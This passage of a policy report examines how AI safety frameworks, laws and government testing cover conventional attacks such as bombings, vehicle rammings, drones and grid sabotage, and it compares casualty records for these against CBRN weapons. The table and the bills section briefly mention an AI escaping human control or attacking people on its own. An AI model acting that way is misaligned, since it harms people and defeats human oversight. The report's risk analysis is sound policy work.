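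DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) reports that developers were already told in the 2024 version to keep sensitive data from high-risk fields, including missiles, out of training data. Unlike a threshold, this safeguard restricts what a model learns and does not depend on a test of what it can do. Missiles have more to do with arms control than with most terrorism. An explosive drone can be used for similar attacks, but the passage doesn't mention drones, and its wording is even further from covering homemade bombs, cars and arson.

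| Instrument | Conventional attack planned by a person with AI help | Similar attack by an AI acting alone | Severity bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Not covered | Covered if it would be murder or assault; damage to property alone usually is not | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Not covered | Same as California | Same as California |
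| EU code of practice | Covered only if the developer identifies it as a systemic risk | Covered as loss of control if humans cannot reliably direct or stop the model | No number of deaths |
| China, Framework 2.0 | Missiles named; the four methods in this report are not | A general concern about AI escaping human control | No number of deaths in the weapons passage |

### Where the lists came from

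OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework combines California's severity bar with the EU's four required categories, which helps explain why it has no category for explosives.

The first company frameworks appeared well over a year before the EU code and SB 53, so these laws are not why developers originally left out conventional attacks. California's legislators described voluntary frameworks as an existing industry best practice, and the chairs who drafted the EU chapter say they used feedback from AI companies, civil society and independent experts. Lawmakers probably took much of their list of risks from earlier work on AI safety, including the companies' own, and writing that list into law has given companies a reason to keep it.

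### Government testing in the United States

The main federal body that tests frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for pre-release evaluations and other research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements in 2024.

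By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI's core work is evaluating cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks. This list leaves out explosives, as well as the radiological and nuclear weapons that CBRN covers. The agreements are voluntary.

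CAISI's instructions from the White House are broader. *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) tells CAISI to lead evaluations of national security risks together with agencies that have expertise in cyber and "CBRNE" risks. The government has since renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to reflect that plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The "E" stands for explosives, so CAISI has a policy basis for testing whether models help with them, but there is little public sign that it does so. The term would not cover vehicle attacks or arson.

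The next major federal step, Executive Order 14409, was narrower. President Donald Trump signed it on June 2, 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

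A model that was exceptionally useful to bombers but mediocre at hacking would not reach that threshold. The order says it creates no mandatory licensing or approval before release, even for models that do reach it. Its section on crime also focuses on hacking. It directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or who use AI during such a break-in to further another crime. A saboteur who used AI to hack a power company before attacking a substation might fall under that instruction, but one who used AI only to plan the physical attack would not.

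### The British institute

The remit of Britain's AI Security Institute could more easily include conventional attacks. When the government changed the institute's name from "AI Safety Institute" in February 2025, it also announced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and counterterrorism. The government gave fraud and child sexual abuse as its examples of AI-enabled crime, and listed chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks as further priorities.

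Bombing, ramming a crowd and sabotaging a railway are all crimes, so the team could presumably study them without a new mandate. But its remit does not require it to do so, and the government did not single out conventional attacks in the announcement.

### Bills in Congress

Three proposals, none of which is law, would give the US government more power over frontier models. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, describes them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

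Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That liability rule seems to fit an AI that attacks people on its own better than one that helps a bomber on request.

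Stronger powers would make little difference to conventional attacks if the new regulator kept the existing list of risks. The regulator could consider how useful a model would be for carrying out bombings if it could block models for being "dangerous" in general, but not if it had to show a CBRN or cyber danger.

The Generative AI Terrorism Risk Assessment Act, a bill from Representative August Pfluger, would require the Department of Homeland Security to assess each year how terrorist organizations use generative AI to threaten the United States. Because the bill focuses on terrorist organizations rather than particular weapons, the assessment could cover bombs and vehicles as well as CBRN weapons. It would inform officials and Congress, but the bill would not require anyone to test a model or give developers a threshold to meet.

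### Agencies that already handle bombs and drones

Outside AI policy, many government agencies deal with conventional attacks. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives regulates the American explosives industry, and the FBI leads investigations of terrorist bombings. The Federal Aviation Administration sets the rules for flying drones, while the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security have legal powers to stop threatening ones. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves physical security standards for the most important parts of the electricity grid. Local police are mainly responsible for dealing with vehicle attacks, with advice and support from federal agencies.

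None of these agencies has announced a regular programme to test whether frontier models help people carry out such attacks. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has run covert tests (see "Tests of AI models on bombing and infrastructure attacks"), but it is not responsible for managing the risk.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, comes closest to connecting the two fields. It has long had an Office for Bombing Prevention, and the June 2026 order gives the agency a part in designing the tests for frontier models. The order limits those tests to cyber capabilities, so the agency's bomb specialists have no assigned role in them.

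## The casualty record of bombs and vehicle attacks

Terrorists have killed far more people with bombs than with CBRN weapons. Several bombs have killed more than 100 people each, and one driver killed 86 in a vehicle attack. No terrorist bombing or recorded CBRN attack by a non-state group has killed 1,000 people. Past death tolls therefore can't explain why developers' frameworks include CBRN weapons and leave out explosives, so the case for that choice has to rest on possible future attacks.

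### What the databases count

Most studies of terrorists' weapons use the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), which researchers at the University of Maryland compile from media reports of attacks since 1970. Its death tolls include attackers who died. *Regional Variation in Causes of Injuries among Terrorism Victims for Mass Casualty* says that the GTD may miss attacks in countries that restrict the press, but that the gap is probably modest. The data are also getting old. *Trends and characteristics of terrorist attacks using edged weapons over five decades*, a study from August 2026, uses GTD records that end in 2020.

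More recent figures come from the Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), which uses a commercial database that starts in 2007. It counts 2,944 attacks and 5,582 deaths in 2025, or just under two deaths per attack.

The two databases can differ by a factor of two or more. The Institute's highest toll for any year is 10,882 deaths, in 2015. *Patterns of thoracic injury in bomb blast victims*, a medical paper, gives 20,309 deaths for 2019, when terrorism had been declining for several years.

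Different definitions explain some of the gap. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, found 38,255 deadly attacks in the GTD for 1970–2007, but only 13,274 in the RAND-MIPT database for 1968–2007. The GTD's second-deadliest event in that period was a massacre of 1,180 Tutsi refugees in Rwanda, which RAND-MIPT leaves out.

Action on Armed Violence, a British charity, counts people killed or injured by explosive weapons, whether an army or an armed group used them. Its totals include shelling and air strikes, so using them to measure the toll of terrorist bombs would exaggerate it.

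### Deaths per attack

**Explosives.** *Half-a-Century of Terrorist Attacks* (Tin, Margus and Ciottone, 2021) counted 168,003 attacks in the GTD from 1970 to 2019, after excluding ambiguous cases. Attackers used explosives in 49 percent of them, or about 82,000, and firearms in 27 percent. Together, the two caused 67 percent of all deaths, or about 228,000. This total is high mainly because there were so many attacks with these weapons, which killed roughly 1.8 people each, slightly below the average of 2.1 for all terrorism.

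Most bombings kill nobody. American records for 1983–2002, which include bombings with no political motive, list 36,110 incidents and 699 deaths, or about one death for every 52 incidents. The Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 killed 168 people, almost a quarter of those deaths.

Vehicle rammings are much rarer than bombings. Medical Xpress (2017) describes a study of 2,817 terrorist attacks in North America, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand between 2002 and 2016. Attackers drove vehicles into people in 5.4 percent of them, or about 150, and used explosives in 49 percent.

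*Factors Associated with the Number of Injured and Fatalities in Motor Vehicle* (Valiño, Castro-Delgado et al., 2024) covers 46 rammings from 2000 to 2021 that killed 206 people and injured 1,430, an average of 4.5 deaths per attack. This average can't be fairly compared with the figure for terrorism in general, which is less than half as high, because the study included only attacks that killed or injured at least five people and excluded any with missing data or a second weapon. The 2016 Nice attack caused 86 of the deaths, and without it the average falls to 2.7.

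Valiño and colleagues also included rammings with no terrorist motive. St-Pierre (2025) argues in *Hostile Vehicle Attacks* that people wrongly treat vehicle attacks only as terrorism, and that the data on them are poor. The broader count seems more useful for assessing AI risk, since a developer has little reason to care whether a driver who asked its model for help had a political motive.

*A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) records 565 CBRN events involving non-state actors from 1990 to 2020, with 980 deaths and 7,649 injuries. Chemical agents caused nearly all the deaths, and radiological and nuclear events caused none. The database includes plots and threats that never led to an attack, which lowers the average number of casualties per event, and it leaves out crimes with no ideological motive.

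| Attacks counted | Years | Number | Deaths | Deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All terrorism in the GTD | 1970–2019 | 168,003 | 339,435 | 2.1 |
| Explosives and firearms in the GTD | 1970–2019 | about 127,000 | about 228,000 | about 1.8 |
| US bombings with any motive | 1983–2002 | 36,110 | 699 | 0.02 |
| Rammings that killed or injured at least five people | 2000–2021 | 46 | 206 | 4.5 |
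| Non-state CBRN events, including plots and threats | 1990–2020 | 565 | 980 | 1.7 |
| – chemical | 1990–2020 | 434 | 965 | 2.2 |
| – biological | 1990–2020 | 123 | 19 | 0.15 |

A typical chemical attack therefore kills about as many people as a typical terrorist attack of any kind, but the total death tolls differ. Even if bombs caused only a tenth of the 228,000 deaths from explosives and firearms, they killed about 23 times as many people as CBRN weapons did. One count covers 20 more years than the other, but that cannot explain so large a gap. *Terrorist bombing*, a medical review from 2006, also put the toll of bombings orders of magnitude above that of chemical and biological incidents.

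The death toll from chemical attacks is uncertain. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* reports 353 incidents but only 44 deaths, compared with the 965 deaths that Tin and colleagues found over a shorter period. It attributes seven deaths and 500 injuries to the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo, probably confusing it with an earlier attack by the same group in Matsumoto. *October 7th 2023 mass casualty incident in southern Israel* gives 500 injuries for Matsumoto and 5,500 for Tokyo. This error is far too small to explain the difference between the two death tolls, so the studies must have used very different rules for what to include. On either count, CBRN weapons killed far fewer people than bombs.

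In the GTD, the average chemical attack injured about 50 people and the average biological attack about 29, compared with three for terrorism as a whole. These averages are largely due to a few incidents, including the Tokyo attack and a 1984 food poisoning campaign in Oregon that made 751 people ill and killed nobody. A severity threshold that includes injuries, as California's does, therefore gives more weight to CBRN weapons than one based on deaths alone.

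### Attacks with at least 50, 100 and 1,000 deaths

Many bombings have killed at least 100 people. Bombs killed about 500 people in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007 and 587 in Mogadishu, Somalia, in 2017. Together, those two attacks killed more than all 565 CBRN events. Earlier bombings killed about 300 people in Beirut in 1983, 329 on an Air India flight in 1985, 270 at Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, and 168 in Oklahoma City.

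The attack in Nice is the only car or truck ramming known to have killed at least 50 people. The January 2025 attack in New Orleans, one of the deadliest in the United States, killed 14.

The 565 CBRN events killed 980 people in total, so none can have killed 1,000, at most nine can have killed 100 or more, and at most 19 can have killed 50 or more. The biological events killed 19 people in total, so none of them killed 50. The Tokyo attack, the best-known CBRN case, killed more than a dozen people.

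| Attacks | At least 50 deaths | At least 100 deaths | At least 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist bombings | Many | Many, including the six above | None |
| Rammings by car or truck | Nice, 2016 | None | None |
| Non-state CBRN events, 1990–2020 | 19 at most | 9 at most | None |
| All terrorist attacks in 2025 | 15 | 3 | None |

The death threshold therefore determines which methods qualify. At 50 deaths, bombs qualify easily, and vehicle rammings qualify because of a single attack. At 100, rammings no longer qualify. At 1,000, the level in Britain's National Risk Register, bombs, rammings and CBRN weapons all fall short. No threshold based on past deaths would include CBRN weapons and exclude bombs.

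Small differences in how a casualty threshold is worded also matter. The Institute for Economics and Peace reports that only one attack in 2025 killed more than 100 people, but its list of the year's deadliest attacks shows two more with exactly 100 deaths. A threshold of "at least 100" would therefore raise the count from one to three.

Almost all of the 15 attacks on the 2025 list that killed at least 50 people were assaults by armed groups on villages or soldiers, mostly in West and Central Africa. Only one involved a bomb, which al-Shabaab militants set off before they stormed a Somali town. Choosing risks by death toll alone is therefore a problem, because if the only test were how often attackers kill at least 50 people, the frameworks would have more reason to include firearms than vehicles.

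### September 11, 2001

The attacks of September 11 killed 2,977 people, not counting the 19 hijackers, about five times as many as the deadliest bombing. Whether bombs and vehicle attacks have reached the highest casualty threshold depends on how analysts classify the attacks.

September 11 could count as a vehicle attack under the rule that the cause of harm decides the category, because the hijackers used aircraft as weapons. An analyst who focused on the fires could classify it as arson instead. Adding September 11 as one event to the 46 rammings that Valiño and colleagues studied would raise the death toll from 206 to 3,183 and the average from 4.5 to 68. Vehicles would then be the only method covered here that has killed 1,000 people in one attack. Valiño and colleagues exclude aircraft, and without September 11, no vehicle attack has killed more than 86 people.

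Databases also disagree on whether to count one attack or several. Clauset and Woodard use 2,749 deaths, the reported toll in New York alone.

September 11 is best kept separate because nineteen men carried it out with the backing of an international organization, so it is little evidence of what one person with a car can do. It does show that conventional means can kill thousands of people. A developer that sets its threshold at "thousands", as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does, therefore cannot exclude every conventional attack by claiming that none has been that large.

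### Why a few attacks cause so many of the deaths

Averages such as two deaths per attack are misleading because death tolls vary so much. Their distribution is heavy-tailed, which means that very large attacks are rare but far more common than they would be if death tolls clustered around an average, as people's heights do.

Clauset and Woodard describe the larger attacks with a power law:

P(X ≥ x) = (x / xmin)^−(α − 1)

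Here X is the number of people an attack kills, and xmin is the smallest value of X at which the formula fits the data. The exponent α controls how quickly attacks become rarer as they get larger, and a lower α means more large attacks. In the RAND-MIPT data, xmin is 10 and α is 2.4 ± 0.1. The formula therefore applies to the 994 attacks that killed at least 10 people, out of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007.

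For a bar of 100 deaths, the formula gives (100/10)^−1.4, or about 4 percent. For 1,000 deaths, it gives (1,000/10)^−1.4, or about 0.16 percent. Each tenfold increase in the bar thus cuts the number of attacks above it by a factor of 25. If the pattern continues without limit, replacing α − 1 with α − 2 in the formula gives the share of deaths caused by attacks above each bar.

| Bar | Share of attacks with at least 10 deaths | Expected number among 994 | Share of the deaths in those attacks |
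|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths | 10.5% | 104 | 53% |
| 100 deaths | 4.0% | 40 | 40% |
| 1,000 deaths | 0.16% | 1.6 | 16% |

The last row fits the record reasonably well, since RAND-MIPT contains one attack with at least 1,000 deaths, September 11. The table also shows that raising the threshold from 50 deaths to 1,000 would exclude more than 98 percent of the attacks that meet the lower one, and about 70 percent of the deaths in them.

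These figures are sensitive to α. Of attacks that kill at least 10 people, about 0.25 percent kill at least 1,000 if α is 2.3, and 0.1 percent do if it is 2.5. The choice of database matters even more. In the GTD, Clauset and Woodard found an exponent of 2.91 for attacks with at least 39 deaths, although the curve fitted poorly. On that curve, about 0.2 percent of these attacks kill at least 1,000 people, compared with about 1.1 percent on the RAND-MIPT curve.

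Clauset and Woodard tested whether September 11 was a statistical outlier. They removed it from the data, drew 10,000 random resamples of the remaining attacks, fitted a curve to each, and calculated the chance of at least one attack of that size over the 40 years. The power law gave 30 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 20 to 41 percent. Two other curves that fit the data about equally well gave 11 and 19 percent, and letting xmin (the smallest attack size included in the fit) vary gave 35 percent. They concluded that an attack of that size was not statistically unlikely.

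Other statisticians questioned the assumptions. Paddock's *Editorial* (2013) reports doubts about how to model such rare events, and about whether attacks are independent and come from a single unchanging distribution. Attacks in a long campaign by one group, for example, are connected. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) objects to predicting rare events from history alone.

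Clauset and Woodard also forecast a 19 to 46 percent chance of another attack on the scale of September 11 between 2012 and 2021, assuming deadly attacks continued at about 2,000 a year. None happened, but that hardly tests the model, which put the chance below 50 percent.

### Results by weapon

Clauset and Woodard repeated the exercise for each type of weapon. The table gives the chance that each type would have produced at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths between 1968 and 2007. They again left September 11 out of the data, so its classification does not affect the results.

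| Weapon | Estimated chance | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 37% | 17–77% |
| Fire | 14% | 1–34% |
| Firearms | 12% | 2–32% |
| Other or unknown | 6% | 0–24% |
| Chemical or biological | 2% | 0–9% |
| Knives | 1% | 0–2% |
| Any weapon | 56% | 34–84% |

In Clauset and Woodard's estimates, explosives are about 16 times as likely as chemical and biological weapons to cause a catastrophe of that size. Chemical and biological attacks can be very large, but the study found them too rare at every size to make up the difference. It has no separate category for vehicles or for radiological and nuclear weapons.

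The 37 percent figure for explosives deserves some scepticism, because the largest bombing in the data killed about 500 people and the estimate assumes that the pattern continues to attacks more than five times as large. The statistics also do not account for the physical limits of a bomb. The ranking of explosives above chemical and biological weapons is better supported, because it also reflects how many more bombings there have been.

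### How far the record can guide AI risk assessment

**The record reflects the skills attackers had.** It contains attacks that people carried out with the knowledge and help they had, despite efforts to stop them. Clauset and Woodard note that their probabilities therefore depend on past prevention. The Institute for Economics and Peace estimates that authorities foiled 68 percent of adult-only plots between 2022 and 2025, and 97 percent of plots involving a minor. Casualty figures therefore show little of what less capable people wanted to do, though these people are the most likely to gain from a model's advice. The section "The argument that AI adds little to these methods" covers whether AI would make them more successful.

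**Most terrorism deaths occur in conflict zones.** Of the 158,987 terrorism deaths that the Institute counted between 2007 and 2025, 98 percent were in countries at war or in a smaller armed conflict. Many of the killers belonged to groups with fighters, territory and military weapons, which need a chatbot's help less than an isolated novice does. Western countries had 990 deaths in 1,449 attacks over the same period, or about 52 deaths a year. Lone attackers carried out 93 percent of the fatal attacks there in the last five years. The much smaller Western toll is probably a better baseline for the cases that worry AI developers.

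The weapons also differ. Explosives were the most common weapon in the Western attacks of 2002–2016, but in 2025 bombings made up only 16 percent of attacks by Islamic State, the deadliest terrorist group, while armed assaults made up 78 percent.

A pandemic weapon has no precedent. The 19 deaths recorded in 123 biological events provide almost no evidence about the risk from an engineered disease that spreads from person to person. If, for illustration, such a disease had a 1 in 100,000 chance of being released each year and would kill 10 million people, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year, about three times the historical average for all CBRN events. Yet a 50-year record would almost certainly contain no such release.

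This is the best reason for frameworks to treat biological weapons differently from bombs, and it does not depend on past casualties. The argument is much weaker for chemical weapons, which do not spread from person to person and have a long record of limited death tolls. Google's lower CBRN threshold, which covers attacks that fall short of severe harm, is even harder to justify this way while bombs have no threshold.

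For bombs and vehicles, the record is a better guide to the size of a single attack. In half a century of attempts, some by well-funded organizations, no bombing has killed 1,000 people, and better advice is unlikely to make one bomb kill millions. The number of attacks could change more easily than their size. Twenty additional bombings with 40 deaths each would kill 800 people, but none would reach a severity threshold of 50 deaths per incident.

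## The casualty record of drones and physical sabotage

Drone attacks by non-state groups have killed about one person each on average, and physical sabotage has rarely killed anyone directly. Based on past deaths alone, the case for a threshold is weaker for both than for bombs. But armed groups are using drones much more often than before, and sabotage does harm beyond deaths at the scene. A long blackout can kill people in their homes, and an attack on a pipeline can cost more than a billion dollars without hurting anyone.

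### Drone attacks by non-state groups

Haugstvedt (2024), in *Still Aiming at the Harder Targets*, found 1,122 attacks with armed drones by non-state groups between 2006 and 2023. They killed 494 people and injured 868. Attacks with a known death toll killed an average of 0.79 people. About 200 of the deaths came from two attacks on military sites, in Yemen in 2020 and Syria in 2023, in which the attackers also fired missiles. Without those two attacks, the average falls to about 0.47.

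Using a database that supports the US State Department's terrorism statistics, Cubukcu (2024) counted 810 drone attacks and about 1,300 deaths from 2018 to September 2024. That is more than twice Haugstvedt's death toll from fewer attacks. The two counts differ even for the 2020 attack in Yemen, which killed 79 soldiers by Cubukcu's count and 111 by Haugstvedt's. Much of the gap between the totals probably comes from assaults in which drones were one weapon among several, since compilers can attribute all or none of the deaths to the drones.

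| Source | Attacks counted | Number | Deaths | Deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haugstvedt | Non-state groups worldwide, 2006–2023 | 1,122 | 494 | 0.79 where known |
| Cubukcu | Terrorism by non-state groups worldwide, 2018 to September 2024 | 810 | about 1,300 | about 1.6 |

Whether drones have killed more people per year than CBRN weapons depends on the database used. Non-state actors killed 980 people with CBRN weapons over 31 years, an average of 32 a year. Drones killed an average of 27 people a year by Haugstvedt's total and more than 190 by Cubukcu's.

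The low average partly reflects what the attackers aimed at. Half of the attacks in Haugstvedt's data were against military targets, 79 percent used a single drone, and defenders intercepted 37 percent. Haugstvedt concludes that these groups were not trying to cause mass casualties. The record is therefore a poor guide to what a drone could do to an unprotected crowd.

Armed drones have also spread well beyond the Middle East and North Africa, where 91 percent of the attacks Haugstvedt recorded took place. ACLED, an organization that tracks political violence, found in *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) that 469 non-state groups had used drones in attacks at least once in five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025.

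**The Sahel.** The first known drone attack by an armed group in this region south of the Sahara came in September 2023, when JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, dropped two explosives on a rival militia in Mali. Neither went off. Using ACLED data, Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues (2026) report in *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* that JNIM had carried out 187 drone attacks by mid-November 2026, or 235 together with Mali's Tuareg separatists. The separatists told them that Ukrainians had trained their pilots on a 30-day course. UN experts reported that Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to its African branches. In both cases the groups learned from experienced people, so any claim that a chatbot made the difference would have to show that it added to what such trainers can provide.

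**Nigeria.** Solano (2026) reports in *Drone Terror Rising* that Islamic State West Africa Province used armed drones in four simultaneous attacks on Nigerian forces in October 2025. The group's totals are still small. Corey-Boulet and colleagues count 15 uses of attack drones since 2024. Earlier in 2026, ACLED's Serwat counted 16 incidents, of which 10 were attacks and the rest surveillance.

In Colombia, ACLED recorded one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, The Guardian reports, while the defence ministry recorded none, 61 and 333. The Global Terrorism Index lists 77 for 2024 and 2025 together, according to ReliefWeb. The ministry's total for those two years is about five times the Index's, but the ACLED and ministry figures both rise steeply from year to year. Most of the attacks targeted police, soldiers and rival groups.

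**Mexico.** Haugstvedt could verify only 22 cartel attacks up to 2023. Mexican officials report far more, but without the dates and places researchers would need to check them.

These regional counts have no matching death tolls, so they show how fast the method is spreading but very little about how deadly it has become.

### What armies have done with drones

Military use shows what drones can do with money, factories and trained crews behind them. In June 2025 Ukraine struck Russian military sites with drones that its agents had smuggled into Russia months earlier. Ukraine said it used 117 of them (Daily Maverick, 2025). *Drohnen in Afrikas Kriegen* (Schlindwein, 2026) reports that drones have killed thousands of civilians in Sudan's civil war. *A Recurring Pattern* (Vandermeersch, 2026) documents drone strikes by Mali's army in civilian areas. The strikes reportedly killed civilians,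 though the government says it hits only terrorists.

The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts* counts at least 900 drone strikes in Africa since 2011, by all users, that killed more than 3,000 people. That is over three deaths per strike, about four times Haugstvedt's average for non-state groups. Many of these strikes involved large military aircraft that no lone attacker could buy.

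In the deadliest recent case, on December 4, 2025, drones hit a kindergarten in Kalogi, Sudan, then paramedics moving the survivors, then a hospital. The World Health Organization put the toll at 114 dead, including 63 children (Associated Press' *WHO says 114 people were killed, including 63 children* (2025)). A local official blamed the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary force fighting Sudan's army (Dhaka Tribune's *WHO says 114 killed in strikes on Sudan kindergarten, hospital* (2025)). ACLED classes the force as a non-state group, but it holds territory and fights as an army, so the case is hard to classify as state or non-state.

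Kalogi would meet a threshold of 50 deaths, and even one of 100, if the three strikes count as one incident. The 2020 attack in Yemen would also meet the threshold of 50, but the attackers used missiles as well as drones. No small group or lone attacker, the kinds of attacker AI developers mostly worry about, has killed a comparable number of people using drones alone.

### Could a drone swarm be a weapon of mass destruction?

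Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, argues that one kind of drone swarm, armed and fully autonomous, belongs in the same category as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A shorter article for the Modern War Institute defines fully autonomous swarms as moving and choosing targets by themselves. Drones in any swarm share information and adjust to one another without a person directing each of them, which distinguishes them from "drones en masse", large numbers of drones that are merely launched together.

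Official definitions of WMD conflict, so Kallenborn asks why people set these weapons apart at all, and finds three reasons.

- **Scale of harm.** A swarm can grow until it passes any threshold. Ten thousand drones with large bombs would cause mass casualties on any definition.
- **Morality.** People condemn WMD partly because they kill civilians and soldiers alike. Kallenborn thought that autonomous weapons would be unable to tell the two apart reliably for some time.
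- **Means of injury.** WMD work through disease, poison or radiation. Swarms use ordinary bullets and explosives, so they fail this test.

Kallenborn considers the first two enough. The argument from scale depends on how few people a swarm needs, since ten thousand soldiers with rifles would also pass any threshold. Kallenborn points out that nobody could find a pilot for every drone in a swarm of tens of thousands, so a swarm that large would have to pick its own targets, and a handful of people could then launch it. The moral argument is more likely to weaken as technology improves. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines may one day distinguish civilians from soldiers better than people do, and a swarm that could do so would be less like a nerve agent, however many people it killed.

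Critics can point out that small drones carry little and run out of power quickly. At Haugstvedt's average of 0.79 deaths per attack, it would take more than 60 attacks to kill 50 people. Kallenborn accepts that swarms are less lethal than traditional WMD and that power limits how long they can stay in an area. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, replies that armies need drones that can destroy vehicles and spare their own troops, whereas someone who wants to kill civilians indiscriminately needs neither ability. That is a fair reason to distrust battlefield averages, but it doesn't show that anyone has built such a weapon.

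Supply is a harder obstacle for terrorists. Lyammouri and Milnes (2026), in *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, studied 245 incidents in West and Central Africa and judged that armed groups there probably lack drones more than skill. In the largest attack, in March 2026, Tuareg separatists used about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp in Gao, Mali. News reports called it a swarm, as do Lyammouri and Milnes, though they note that it does not meet the stricter definitions of NATO and the US Department of Homeland Security, which require drones to act autonomously and communicate in flight. Choussat expects supply to become less of an obstacle, since the parts are ordinary consumer goods and a friendly government could supply finished weapons. Choussat also predicts that swarms of thousands will eventually be available to everyone, perhaps within 5 to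 15 years.

Defences also work better against drones than against a disease. Kallenborn cites an inventory of 537 counter-drone systems on the market in 2020. Defenders intercepted every drone in the two largest attacks in Haugstvedt's data, which involved 17 and 14 drones. But both attacks were against a military base or ships under military protection. Choussat argues that more autonomous drones will defeat some current defences and that no government can protect a whole city.

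For now, the swarm argument applies mainly to states. Kallenborn knew of no true swarm in combat and expected non-state groups to find the software especially hard. The argument still matters for AI developers because the AI would be inside the weapon, controlling its flight and selecting whom to hit. Testing whether a chatbot gives useful advice would not measure that risk. Among the company frameworks, only Meta's drone-swarm scenario comes close to addressing it.

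### Attacks on infrastructure

Physical attacks on power grids have caused long outages but few deaths. In April 2013, gunmen fired on a substation near San Jose, California, and caused about $15 million in damage. The utility rerouted power and avoided a major blackout. Nobody was hurt, and the police never publicly identified the attackers.

In December 2022 someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 customers lost power, some for days. An 87-year-old woman who relied on an oxygen machine died during the outage, and the state medical examiner ruled her death a homicide. Later that month two men damaged four substations in Washington State, cutting power to more than 14,000 customers. Prosecutors said the men did it to cover a burglary.

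Berlin has had two larger attacks. In September 2025 arsonists cut power to about 50,000 homes and businesses in the south-east of the city, some of them for more than two days. In January 2026 another arson attack cut power to about 45,000 households and 2,200 businesses in the south-west during freezing weather, and the last of them got it back after four days. Far-left groups claimed both attacks. Neither fire killed anyone directly.

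The International Institute for Strategic Studies collects suspected and confirmed cases of Russian sabotage in Europe. Most of these operations killed nobody. In *The Scale of Russian Sabotage Operations Against Europe's Critical Infrastructure* (2025), the institute found that attacks rose by 246 percent between 2023 and 2024. The figure depends on which incidents researchers attribute to Russia, and some of the rise may reflect closer attention.

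Some acts of sabotage that appear in casualty databases with zero deaths could have killed people. In July 2024 parcels caught fire at freight centres in Leipzig and Birmingham, in what Western officials believe was a Russian operation. Germany's domestic intelligence chief later said that only luck had kept the Leipzig parcel from igniting in flight and bringing down an aircraft.

### Deaths from blackouts and industrial disasters

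Deaths caused by a blackout are easy to miss. People die of heat or cold, of carbon monoxide from generators, or because medical equipment stops, and a doctor may record only heart failure. Researchers therefore estimate *excess deaths*, the number beyond what they would expect for that place and season.

*Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) examines deaths in New York City during the August 2003 blackout, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Officials had attributed six deaths in the city to the blackout, but Anderson and Bell found that deaths rose by 28 percent, or about 90 deaths.

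New York had about 8 million residents, so 90 deaths is roughly one for every 90,000 people. At that rate, an outage would have to affect about 4.4 million people to kill 50. The Berlin attack of January 2026 affected about 100,000, which would mean one extra death, or a few more if the cold and the longer duration raised the risk. Saboteurs have not yet caused a blackout on the scale of 2003 in either country.

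Longer outages have killed many more people, but during storms that were themselves dangerous. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, more than 4 million homes and businesses lost power. The state counted 246 deaths, and BuzzFeed News estimated about 700 from mortality data. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in 2017, restoring power to the whole island took almost a year. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths over about five months. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore et al., 2018) used a household survey to estimate 4,645, with a range from 793 to 8,498. Neither study isolates the deaths caused by the power failure alone.

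Failures at dams and chemical plants have killed far more people. When the Banqiao dam and others nearby collapsed in a typhoon in China in 1975, the floods killed about 26,000 people by the official count, and estimates that include famine and disease exceed 200,000. The gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984 killed several thousand people within days or weeks and many more over the following years.

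These numbers come from the worst accidents among many thousands of sites over half a century, so they are not estimates of an attack's likely result. The accidents usually required several causes to coincide, such as extreme weather and years of neglect, and an attacker can't arrange most of them. Regulators and engineers also changed their practices afterwards. But an attack could still be worse than these accidents, because an attacker can choose the time and place.

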